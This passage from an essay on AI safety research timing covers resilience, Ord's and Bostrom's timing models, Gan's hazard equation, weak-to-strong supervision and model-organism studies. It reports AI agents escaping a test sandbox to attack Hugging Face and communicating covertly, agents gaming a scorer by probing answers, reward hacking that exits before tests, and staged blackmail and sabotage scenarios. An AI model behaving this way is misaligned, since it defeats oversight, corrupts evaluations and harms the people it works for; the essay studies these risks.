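Wildavsky still favoured anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Midair collisions arguably met both conditions once airlines were trying out TCAS. Advanced AI meets neither very well, so his criteria would put most of the effort into resilience. However, anyone who thinks that some AI failures would be irreversible will want to add whether recovery is possible as a third condition.

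Resilience also takes preparation. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies and governments should respond together when prevention fails. Wildavsky might have made the same criticism. Institutions responsible for nuclear safety and pandemics developed their emergency arrangements over decades of practice, often after serious failures. Mengesha doubts that AI will allow this kind of learning by doing, because the harm could be greater and the time to respond shorter.

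As a remedy, Mengesha tentatively proposes a public registry of emergency plans. A public authority would describe a scenario, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to make itself more capable. Each developer, cloud company and government agency would file a plan stating what would trigger its response, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The authority could look for gaps and conflicts before anyone needed the plans. Mengesha still thinks prevention deserves priority where a failure could threaten human survival. A working registry would make recovery easier, but someone would first have to imagine the scenarios.

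### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made resilience central to their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and organisations' adoption of those products as separate processes. They expect adoption to be slow, because organisations have to change how they work, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

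A hospital or an electricity company will not normally give a new system control over anything important until it has performed reliably on less important tasks. People should therefore be able to discover most faults while they are still easy to correct. Because this argument depends on how organisations behave, it can hold even if models improve very quickly.

The incidents of 2026 were awkward for this argument, because OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while still in testing, before cautious customers could spend years deciding whether to trust them. Kapoor and Narayanan responded with a long essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, titled *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. It describes two opposing reactions. AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents learned to reason covertly, while security practitioners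 mostly saw companies that had neglected basic precautions.

Kapoor and Narayanan think both groups have a point. They argue that known methods of AI control would have prevented the attack. Control means securing AI agents, for example by restricting and monitoring what they can do, so that safety does not depend on alignment alone. But they don't think control is a solved problem, and they expect it to keep up with more capable agents only if people invest enough in it. They call for research on better methods, work to turn existing research into usable tools, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

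AI as Normal Technology now takes a position closer to the case for early research than its name suggests. Developers need control methods for more capable agents by the time they start running those agents, so someone has to begin the work beforehand. AI as Normal Technology also identifies a weakness in the idea of learning from experience. If known methods would have stopped the attack, then OpenAI needed to apply what others had already learned, not learn it again from an accident.

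### Safety that exists only in operation

Some security practitioners go further and argue that a system has no safety of its own before someone uses it. They say safety is a relationship between the system and its surroundings, so the developer cannot fully establish it before release. For example, one company might use a language model to draft advertisements while another uses the same model to rank emergency patients. A tendency to play down vague symptoms would be harmless in the advertisements but could kill a patient, and the developer, who never sees the patients, would have difficulty noticing the problem.

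Older industries divide the work this way. Airlines need their own safety management no matter how well Boeing or Airbus built the aircraft. Hospitals report side effects that appear only in drug combinations or patient groups that the original trials did not include. In 2011, US banking regulators told banks to manage the risk that a mathematical model is wrong or that staff misuse it, even if an outside company supplied the model. The regulators also told banks to have knowledgeable people who had not built the model look for its faults.

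*Agentic AI can be given access to digital public infrastructure only after they pass a security check*, a column in the Indian business newspaper Mint, applies similar reasoning to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found leaked passwords or similar credentials on a public website while looking for something else, and that discovery led to what they did next. No designer could have foreseen every such circumstance, so the column argues that it is futile to seek a form of alignment that works in all of them, and recommends securing the systems that agents can reach. After the attack, Hugging Face replaced all its access credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and limited what an intruder could do next time.

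These examples make a good case that hospitals, banks and other users need their own safety expertise. They are much weaker evidence that developers should put off safety work until their systems are in use. Drug companies run trials before a medicine goes on sale, and later monitoring supplements those trials. The Hugging Face attack happened during the developer's own testing, before there were any customers to supervise the agents. Even the remedy in Mint, securing systems before an agent misbehaves, is a form of preparation.

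### Iterative deployment and accident reports

OpenAI has a policy of iterative deployment, releasing systems in stages and correcting the faults found in use before the next stage. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explained that the company had once expected AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to world-changing ones. Developers could then only practice for the jump by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. The company now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers make each system safe by learning from the one before.

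The policy worked roughly as intended in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI's tests before release had not specifically measured flattery. Users complained within days, and the company withdrew the update and promised to test for the fault in future.

Learning safety by building and using systems will keep working only if faults appear quickly and developers fix them before the next stage. OpenAI itself has become less sure about the pace. In September 2026 it said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026).

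Altman compared AI with aviation at a Salesforce conference on 15 September 2026. "Some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology," he said, and he pointed to the FAA and the NTSB as models, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). He called the Hugging Face attack the worst accident OpenAI had seen, and Constantin reports that he named loss of control and the concentration of power as the industry's two big challenges. He still said he was "very confident" that the industry could develop AI safely, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘confident’ industry can police AI safety*.

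Financial Express' *'Trust us'* reports Altman's clarification that he had not meant to equate the attack with a plane crash, which is much worse. He meant that companies should learn quickly from even small accidents, and might then avoid one on that scale. So he was asking for something closer to the confidential reports that pilots file on their own mistakes, not for tombstone learning.

The next day OpenAI announced a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models and published six previously undisclosed incidents. The framework covers unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, from development through public use. An incident can qualify even if it harmed no one and fits no pattern, according to Khaleej Times. OpenAI will also publish some reports before it has fully corrected the behaviour, so that other developers can look for the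 same problem, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

This would give developers more to learn from than serious accidents alone. But the reports are OpenAI's account of its own conduct, whereas aviation has an outside investigator and a regulator that can force airlines to act. The long wait for TCAS showed that aviation needed that power as well as the information.

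### Trials that people can survive

The main objection to all of these arguments is irreversibility, since trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Those who favour learning by use answer that the first trials need not be fatal ones. The Wrights began by flying over sand, and both Wildavsky and Altman hope to learn from small accidents before large ones. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* gives a precedent from computer security. In November 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that he intended only to measure the size of the early internet. A mistake in the code made it spread much faster than he expected, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The accident prompted people to prepare for the deliberate attacks that came later. Silicon Prairies argues that people should even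 welcome limited incidents of this kind.

The answer depends on small failures coming first and resembling the large ones closely enough for people to learn from them. That was true of the Morris worm, but it might not be true of a system that behaves well until the stakes are high, like Yudkowsky's dishonest borrower. Sceptics reply that this assumes patient scheming, and that current systems provide little evidence of it. OpenAI's agents communicated secretly during the Hugging Face attack, which somewhat weakens the reply. However, they were apparently trying to find out how an evaluation graded them, and people discovered what they had done.

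Keeping the trials small is also difficult in practice. The Wrights could judge which falls they were likely to survive because they knew how high they were flying and what they would land on. OpenAI was running a benchmark inside a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world, but the trial became much larger than planned when its agents got out and attacked another company.

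## The case for timing the research to the approach of the system

Some safeguards may have to exist before the system that needs them, but researchers who start very early risk preparing for the wrong system. To address both concerns, they can do a little of the work early and most of it once the system is close enough for them to see what it will be like. They then have to decide which work to do early and how close the system must be before they start the rest.

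### Ord's five factors

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, the philosopher Toby Ord asked how the value of an hour's work on existential risks depends on when someone does it. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. He found one reason to wait and four reasons to start now.

Ord's reason for waiting is that early work loses value because people know little about a distant problem, an effect he calls nearsightedness. He imagines a woman who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. It may turn out that AI was not the most serious risk, that she studied the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. Nobody could blame her for not knowing this, but she would have achieved more by starting later.

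Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later. He did not derive the figure, but a few ordinary uncertainties could produce it. Suppose a researcher in 2014 had an even chance of picking the right risk, an even chance of picking the right approach to it, and an even chance that nobody else would have done the work, and that later tools would have halved the time it took. The early work is then worth 0.5⁴ of the later work, or about 6 percent.

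The reasons to start early are course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth. Course setting means checking whether the effort is heading in the right direction, and an early correction prevents more wasted work than a late one. Self-improvement means a lasting gain in skill, organisation or influence. A degree, for example, is more useful at the start of a career, when there are more years left to use it. Growth means investing money or recruiting people now so that more work can be done later. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting might yield a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

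Serial depth is the number of research steps that must be done one after another, which extra people cannot speed up. Builders, for example, cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before finishing the ninth. Ord was least sure about this factor. The business examples he knew of needed at most a couple of years' lead, and he could not say how the benefit of starting early compared with the danger of spending those years on the wrong problem.

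He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks to later decades. He made exceptions for early research that could show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect for the subject, or give a movement something concrete to gather around. He valued such research mainly for these effects on later work.

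One reader of the essay replied that people learn things from concrete research that they can't learn from planning, so they should try some before choosing a direction. Another asked what happens if nobody knows the date. If AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen only after 20, then people who start early will do a much larger share of the work if AI arrives in 10 years than if it arrives in 50. This is a problem for Ord, because he planned around the median forecast, and very little research would have been done if AI arrived early.

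### When 30 years become five

Ord took his dates from a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among respondents who were in the 100 leading AI researchers. That put most of the danger 25 to 35 years away, so he expected nearsightedness to be a large problem.

Eleven years later, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind were planning for a much earlier date. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they considered it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. They had in mind an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would match the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they expected it to come from the same general methods as existing models.

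Ord's factors have different effects on a five-year timetable. Money invested at 3 percent a year above inflation grows by a factor of 2.4 over 30 years but by only 16 percent over five. Someone who starts a degree may finish it after the system has arrived. A line of research with ten steps of six months each takes five years, so in 2014 it could have waited until the 2030s, but with only five years left it has to start at once. Nearsightedness should also matter less, because researchers can already work with systems roughly like the ones they expect. They still need to know how far results from current systems apply to later ones.

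Ord's own reasoning, applied to a date around 2030, favours direct research now. His guess of a tenth was about research on a threat that seemed a generation away, so quoting it against research in 2026 would be a mistake. It is still somewhat relevant for people who expect a long wait, or who think, like LeCun, that human-level AI depends on breakthroughs nobody has made yet.

### Bostrom's two phases

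Even on a short horizon, it might be best to concentrate the research in the last few months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), gives an argument for this that considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence could extend life expectancy to around 1,400 years. Each year of delay therefore means many deaths that superintelligence might have prevented, but it also gives safety researchers time to make a catastrophe less likely.

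Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and deployment. In Phase 1, researchers have only theories and weaker systems, so he assumes moderate progress. In Phase 2, they have the system itself, so they can run it in a confined setting, increase its capability slowly while they look for faults, and get it to help with the research.

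He therefore expects Phase 2 to begin with a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of fast progress. By then researchers will have solved the easier problems, so he expects progress to fall back to roughly the Phase 1 rate for several years and then become very slow.

With this schedule, the best pause in many of his scenarios lasts between a few months and a few years. A decision-maker who could control both phases would sometimes do best to hurry through Phase 1. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of Phase 1 removes a tenth of the risk and the first year of Phase 2 removes half. Two years of Phase 1 would leave 81 percent of the original risk (0.9 × 0.9), while one year of each phase would leave 45 percent (0.9 × 0.5) with the same launch date.

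Developers can also test the real system once they have it. In one version of the model, a system with catastrophe risk r fails each test with probability r, so a system with an 80 percent risk fails four tests in five on average. A few tests will hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, because both systems usually pass. But even crude tests let a developer launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones, instead of fixing a date in advance.

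Bostrom gives reasons for the schedule, but it is still an assumption, because nobody has measured how quickly safety research advances once AGI exists. The advice to hurry through Phase 1 depends heavily on rapid progress afterwards. It also matters whether anyone could safely spend months studying such a system, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while still in testing.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects instead that Bostrom's paper omits future generations and consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. He is appalled that in some versions of the model, an immediate launch is the best choice even at a 95 percent risk of catastrophe. Bostrom says he is leaving future generations for later work, but Haggstrom thinks he is still responsible for what he chose to publish first. If future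 people count, a catastrophe is far worse relative to a delay, so the best pause would probably be longer. Counting them would not settle whether researchers learn more before or after the system exists.

In *Against racing to AGI*, which came out before Bostrom's paper, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider the claim that alignment research needs more capable models, both as objects of study and as research assistants. They answer that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have only half as long with the models at each level of capability, so researchers can expect to know less about safety by the time any given level arrives.

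Bostrom could reply that a pause in Phase 2 gives the time back at the level where it is most useful. This works only if the pause happens, and a developer that has been racing its competitors may be unable to stop. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including pausing too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

### Gan's hazard equation

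In Bostrom's model, risk falls as time passes, at rates he chooses for each phase. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the research that makes it fall. A frontier developer divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed it ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. During that time the danger at any moment is

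hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

The hazard is the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control, given that it has not happened yet. F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 at the start of the scenario to 1 at the end, and h(F) is the monthly danger of operating a model of that capability. k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained, and speed is the units gained per month, so their product is the monthly danger of moving on to stronger, untried models. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e is about 2.718. Each time S rises by 0.69, the hazard halves.

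Suppose h(F) is 0.02, k(F) is 0.3 and the developer gains 0.1 units of capability a month. With no safety knowledge, the hazard is 0.02 + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.05 a month. If development stops, the 0.03 from capability gains disappears, but the 0.02 remains because the current model is still running. Slowing down without learning anything can therefore increase the total risk, because the developer still takes all the same steps but spends more months exposed to each model. In Gan's scenario, one rule that limits research on stronger models raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research produces nothing.

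If safety research works, S grows each month by the protective knowledge gained from that month's research, which Gan calls the safety yield. He uses a yield of 0.086 when safety research gets its usual 5 percent of computing power. A year of research then adds 12 × 0.086 = 1.03 to S and multiplies the hazard of every later model by e^(−1.03), or 0.36.

This assumes that knowledge gained on early models keeps its full value on later ones. If half of it has lost its value by the time the dangerous model arrives, the year's work contributes only 0.52, and the factor is e^(−0.52), or 0.60. The remaining hazard is then two-thirds higher than if the knowledge had kept its full value, and researchers would have needed two years to get the protection they expected from one. The half is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much knowledge would carry over, but researchers could try to estimate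 the real fraction, which would measure part of what Ord calls nearsightedness.

### When waiting pays

Gan uses the model to work out when a pause in development is worthwhile. In the simplest case, knowledge keeps its value and the developer afterwards resumes the path it would have followed anyway. A short pause then lowers the total risk if

m × A > w

where m is the knowledge gained per month of pause, A is all the hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model. At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only about 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 from the total hazard. The benefit shrinks as development proceeds. From month 15.9 of the 18, a pause at the usual level of safety research does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the hazard lies ahead.

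Waiting might still be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if early knowledge goes out of date. Gan therefore compares two pauses of equal length and with the same share of computing power for safety, one starting at an early date t₁ and the other at a later date t₂. The later pause gives the lower total hazard exactly when

∫ from t₂ to T of λ(u) × [e^(−z₁(u)) − e^(−z₂(u))] du > ∫ from t₁ to t₂ of λ(u) × [1 − e^(−z₁(u))] du + E₂ − E₁

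T is the end of the scenario, and λ(u) is the hazard at date u if the developer never pauses. z₁(u) and z₂(u) are the amounts of extra knowledge from the early and late pauses still useful at date u. E₁ and E₂ are the hazards that build up during those pauses. The left side is the extra protection the later pause gives after t₂. The right side is the protection lost between the two dates by waiting, plus any increase in danger from pausing with a stronger model.

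Gan applies this to a 12-month pause in which computing power that would have gone to building stronger models goes to safety research. In Gan's analysis, the probability of catastrophe without a pause is 75 percent. The results depend on whether safety research yields more as models improve and on how much early knowledge survives to the end.

| Yield at the end compared with the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
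|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| The same | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then it reduces the final risk only from about 30 percent to 27. Losing half the knowledge has a much larger effect, raising the risk by about 16 points when the yield is constant. In this scenario, whether early knowledge carries over matters much more than exactly when the developer pauses.

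Gan mainly asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a limit on how long development may be delayed. In his scenario, the ceiling is about 0.049 a month and the permitted delay is a year. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would create a hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge, S, has to reach at least 4.05, the natural logarithm of that ratio.

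Gan assumes that additional computing power brings diminishing returns, so giving safety research all of the computing power, twenty times its usual share, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. S then grows by 0.236 a month and takes at least 17.2 months to reach 4.05. This resembles Ord's worry about serial depth, since a developer that starts too late cannot make up the time by assigning more resources.

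One way the developer can keep both promises is to do only safety research for a year and then repeat the original development path. Computing power quadruples during that year, so work that would have taken half of it now takes an eighth, and the developer can use the rest for safety. This plan works even if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

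A developer subject to a ceiling also cannot simply choose the pause that gives the lowest total risk, because the hazard may exceed the ceiling before that pause starts. With a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month and the assumptions in the last row of the table, the developer can keep both promises with a 12-month pause only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, research is not productive enough and too much of the knowledge would fade.

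The formulas follow from the model, but the numbers in the scenario are judgments, as Gan says. The 75 percent risk comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as does the guess that strict regulation would reduce it to 40 percent. Gan treated that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculated that a yield of 0.086 would produce such a fall. This rate of research is therefore based on an opinion about policy. Gan notes that other forecasters put the risk much lower, with surveys of AI researchers giving medians of 5 to 10 percent.

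His early pause is also late by Ord's standards. At month 0, AI can already automate software engineering, so the table compares dates within the last 18 months and does not address how much someone should have done in the years before.

### Deferring risks until there is evidence

A developer has to decide which risks to work on now, but can't put numbers like Gan's on most of them. Shah and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind chooses. They favour iterative deployment for most risks, but reject that approach for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. They cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to use calculations to rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

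But preparing for severe harms means acting on weak evidence, and researchers may develop safeguards that prove unworkable or unnecessary. DeepMind compromises by working on risks from capabilities it can already foresee and deferring the more speculative ones. It has deferred work on AI systems that edit their own weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on goal drift (in which a system's aims change as it learns during use), and on the new risks that superintelligence would bring. Shah and colleagues argue that safeguards are much easier to design once people know how a capability will arise, and that some of the worries may prove unfounded.

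For the risks it does not defer, DeepMind wants methods that developers can quickly add to their current way of building models, in case powerful AI arrives soon. DeepMind acknowledges that slower, more theoretical research is also worth funding, but does not make it the company's main approach.

The policy depends on someone noticing in time that a deferred risk has become realistic. DeepMind deferred goal drift partly because models seemed poor at learning new skills during use. Shah and colleagues pointed to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and were then hard for AI systems. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported, in *Claude Opus 5*, that this Anthropic model had scored 97.5 percent on the original version. This reason for waiting had weakened within about a year, and Shah and colleagues had recommended watching for such a change. DeepMind had other reasons for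 deferring the risk, including limits in how current models are built, and a high score on puzzles does not show that a model's goals will drift.

Shah and colleagues also rely on capability growing without large jumps, so that people can see a deferred risk coming. They note that this concerns the relation between capability and inputs such as computing power, and does not guarantee any particular number of months of warning. They acknowledge that if AI speeds up AI research, new capabilities could arrive before anyone has developed safeguards for them. In Gan's scenario, capability grows without jumps but covers the upper half of its range in the last three months. Researchers would have three months to deal with a risk that first became visible at the halfway point, and Gan's fastest possible rate of learning would reduce the hazard by only about half in that time.

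### More productive research

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has a more encouraging argument for doing much of the work now and in the next few years. According to Gan, Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that researchers get much more out of safety work with current models than they could have a few years earlier. Amodei also thinks slowing the growth of capabilities could give researchers another year or two for alignment and testing. If he is right about current models, Ord's expectation that later tools would make the work easier has already come true to some extent.

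Gan replies that this is a reason for optimism but gives a regulator no number to rely on. It also doesn't show that researchers should wait for even better tools. In his scenario, tripling the yield by the end changes the best time to pause only if early knowledge also fades.

The same tools help people build more capable models. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capability research at roughly similar rates in the near future, because both involve tasks such as writing code for experiments and preparing data. If both go twice as fast, safety researchers learn twice as much each month but have half as many months before the next level of capability, so they are no better prepared when it arrives.

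Amodei has also expressed doubts about theory developed before the systems exist. Haggstrom quotes an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Amodei writes that people who do not build AI every day misjudge how hard it is to predict its behaviour from first principles. Haggstrom considers this partly an appeal to authority, and says Amodei should explain any grounds his experience gives him for rejecting a particular prediction of disaster.

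### Leaving the research to AI

If models keep getting better at research, developers could leave much of the safety work to them. In 2023, OpenAI announced a plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align more powerful systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024. DeepMind treats automation as a way to speed up alignment research rather than as its main aim, but it expects that AI may replace human researchers before superintelligence exists. Each generation of aligned systems would then help to align the next.

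This would be nearly the strongest version of Ord's case for waiting. There would be many researchers, they would have the latest systems to study, and much of the work people could do today would be slow by comparison.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who favours using AI labour on safety, has proposed a simple model of what the plan requires. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a developer has a safety range, the highest capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the highest capability it has reached. The developer remains safe as long as the range stays above the frontier. If the range starts 6 units ahead and grows by 1 unit a month while the frontier grows by 2, the frontier catches up after six months. If AI makes both safety and capabilities research three times as fast, the frontier catches up after two.

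AI systems that do research help only if they speed up safety work more than capability work, or if the developer holds back capability development while safety work catches up. Carlsmith calls the ability to do the latter capability restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing weakens this restraint and gives developers a reason to assign most of their AI labour to building stronger models. Even without a race, capability research may be easier to automate than safety research, because a developer can usually measure whether a model has become more capable but often can't tell whether it has become safer.

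The main objection is that a misaligned AI might sabotage the research. For example, it could leave a flaw in the training method for its successor and report that everything had worked. Restricting and monitoring the AI would not fully solve this. Shah and colleagues say these measures aim to prevent severe harm, and that preventing harm does not make a model try its best to align the next one. Original research is also hard to verify. They therefore think developers can hand the work from one generation of models to the next only if they succeed in training an aligned model.

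One proposed method for checking work that people cannot judge unaided has two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. If one copy hides a mistake, the other should expose it. The method could fail if the judge has a consistent bias, or if both copies are misaligned and neither reports the other. Researchers would need to find out how often these failures happen before relying on AI for the rest of the work, so research on checking AI's results is one part that cannot wait for AI systems that can do research.

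## Whether experiments on today's models say anything about later ones

Researchers can't yet observe people supervising an AI system whose work is too complicated for them to judge, so as a stand-in, they can have a weaker model supervise a stronger one and see how the stronger one turns out.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this design at OpenAI. They trained a small language model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a much larger model on the flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect supervisor. They measured success by the share of the difference that the larger model made up:

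performance gap recovered = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of the answers right, and the large model gets 75 percent after training on the small model's answers and 80 percent after training on correct ones. The performance gap recovered is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. It would be 0 if the large model only matched the small model, and 1 if it did as well as it does after training on correct answers.

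One reason to expect more than 0 is that the large model has already learned a great deal from ordinary text, so the labels may only need to indicate which task to do. If it can write complicated code, it may also be able to tell whether the code follows the user's instructions, even if its supervisor can't.

The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, large models recovered almost none of the gap when the smallest models supervised them, but sometimes more than 40 percent when the two models were closer in size. Results were worst on the task nearest to real use, predicting which of several chatbot answers a person would prefer. Developers use such predictors, called reward models, to score answers in reinforcement learning. On this task, large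 models usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. In the example above, a model that could have reached 80 percent accuracy would then reach 62 percent.

One problem was that the large models learned their supervisors' mistakes. On language tasks, stopping the training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers, which nobody would have for superhuman work. Burns and colleagues tried other methods, none of which worked on every task. One added a term to the training objective that rewards the large model for trusting its own answer even when the label disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80. Training in stages, with each model supervising a somewhat larger one, helped on chess but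 not with reward models.

Burns and colleagues say their experiment is probably easier than the real problem, for two reasons. A future model will have been trained on so much human writing that it may be very good at predicting what people would say, and could easily reproduce its supervisors' mistakes. The large models in the experiment had no comparable practice at imitating small models, and the largest copied the fewest mistakes. The large models had also probably been trained on human discussions of many of the tasks, including good answers. A superhuman model could not have been trained on superhuman answers, so its knowledge might be harder to bring out. In a small test of this second difference, image models that had learned from unlabelled pictures still did much better than the weak model that supervised them.

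A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that the main limits on the student come from the weak supervisor and the training objective. According to its proofs, the student does better when the supervisor is accurate and well-calibrated, and when training on the supervisor's labels doesn't go on too long. Developers can choose the objective and the length of training, but they have less control over how well people can judge superhuman work.

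### From a small test to a production model

More recently, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The task was again to predict which chatbot answer people prefer, with a model of half a billion parameters supervising one of 4 billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at best 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

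The 0.97 is hard to interpret because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They sometimes trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. They also changed the answer to a single question, resubmitted, and worked out the correct answer from the change in the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

A better test is whether the agents' ideas work on other tasks. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on checking mathematics and checking code. The best idea worked on both. The other, which relied on the large model's untrained judgments, worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those judgments were much worse.

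Wen and colleagues then tested another method, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the small experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which was within the noise, so the small experiment had not predicted the production result. The method uses Bayes' rule to combine each of the supervisor's labels with the probability that the large model assigns to it. Suppose the supervisor labels A as the better answer and is right 70 percent of the time, but the large model gives A only a 10 percent chance. The combined probability of A is (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 21 percent, so the method changes the label to B. If the large model instead gives A a 50 percent chance, the result is 70 percent and the label stays the same. On the production data, the large model's probabilities were too close to 50 percent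 to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that their way of obtaining these probabilities was too crude, so the method may still work at that scale.

### Training a fault on purpose

Other experiments need a faulty model, so researchers deliberately train one to show a fault they fear. They call this a model organism, and they study it much as biologists study mice they have given a disease. In 2025, for example, Anthropic ran an auditing exercise in which teams searched a model for an objective that other researchers had trained into it.

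The main advantage of planting the objective is that the organisers can tell whether auditors missed it. If auditors find nothing in an ordinary model, they may have missed a hidden objective, or there may be none. But auditors who found nine out of ten planted objectives could expect to do as well on naturally occurring ones only if those were equally easy to find. An objective that developed gradually over long training might leave different traces. Auditors in an exercise also have good reason to think there is something to look for.

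In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks they could pass by cheating. The models learned this reward hacking, and they also developed worse faults that no one had trained directly. They started to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. Researchers call this pattern emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow fault produces much broader misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the study and repeats part of it on another company's model.

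MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a simple remedy, called inoculation prompting. They told the models in their training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this case. The models still cheated, but they did not become broadly misaligned. A plausible explanation is that cheating against users' wishes also teaches a model to disregard those wishes, while cheating with permission does not.

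Jose and Stastny tested this on Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, using 103 coding problems to which they had given incorrect tests. An honest solution would fail, but the model could pass by making the program exit before the tests ran. They then measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two staged scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat. With inoculation prompting, misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never cheated.

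The spread from cheating to other misbehaviour has therefore appeared in models from two companies. It is less certain that inoculation prompting remedies this. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues, who had earlier tried to reproduce the Anthropic study, found no measurable benefit from the technique on their models.

### When a successful fix fails later

Jose and Stastny also looked for a remedy that would survive training the developer doesn't control. They generated about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in training tasks, and trained Llama on them before the reinforcement learning. The documents seemed to work, since the model described reward hacking favourably, kept to this view when challenged, and approved of examples of its own cheating.

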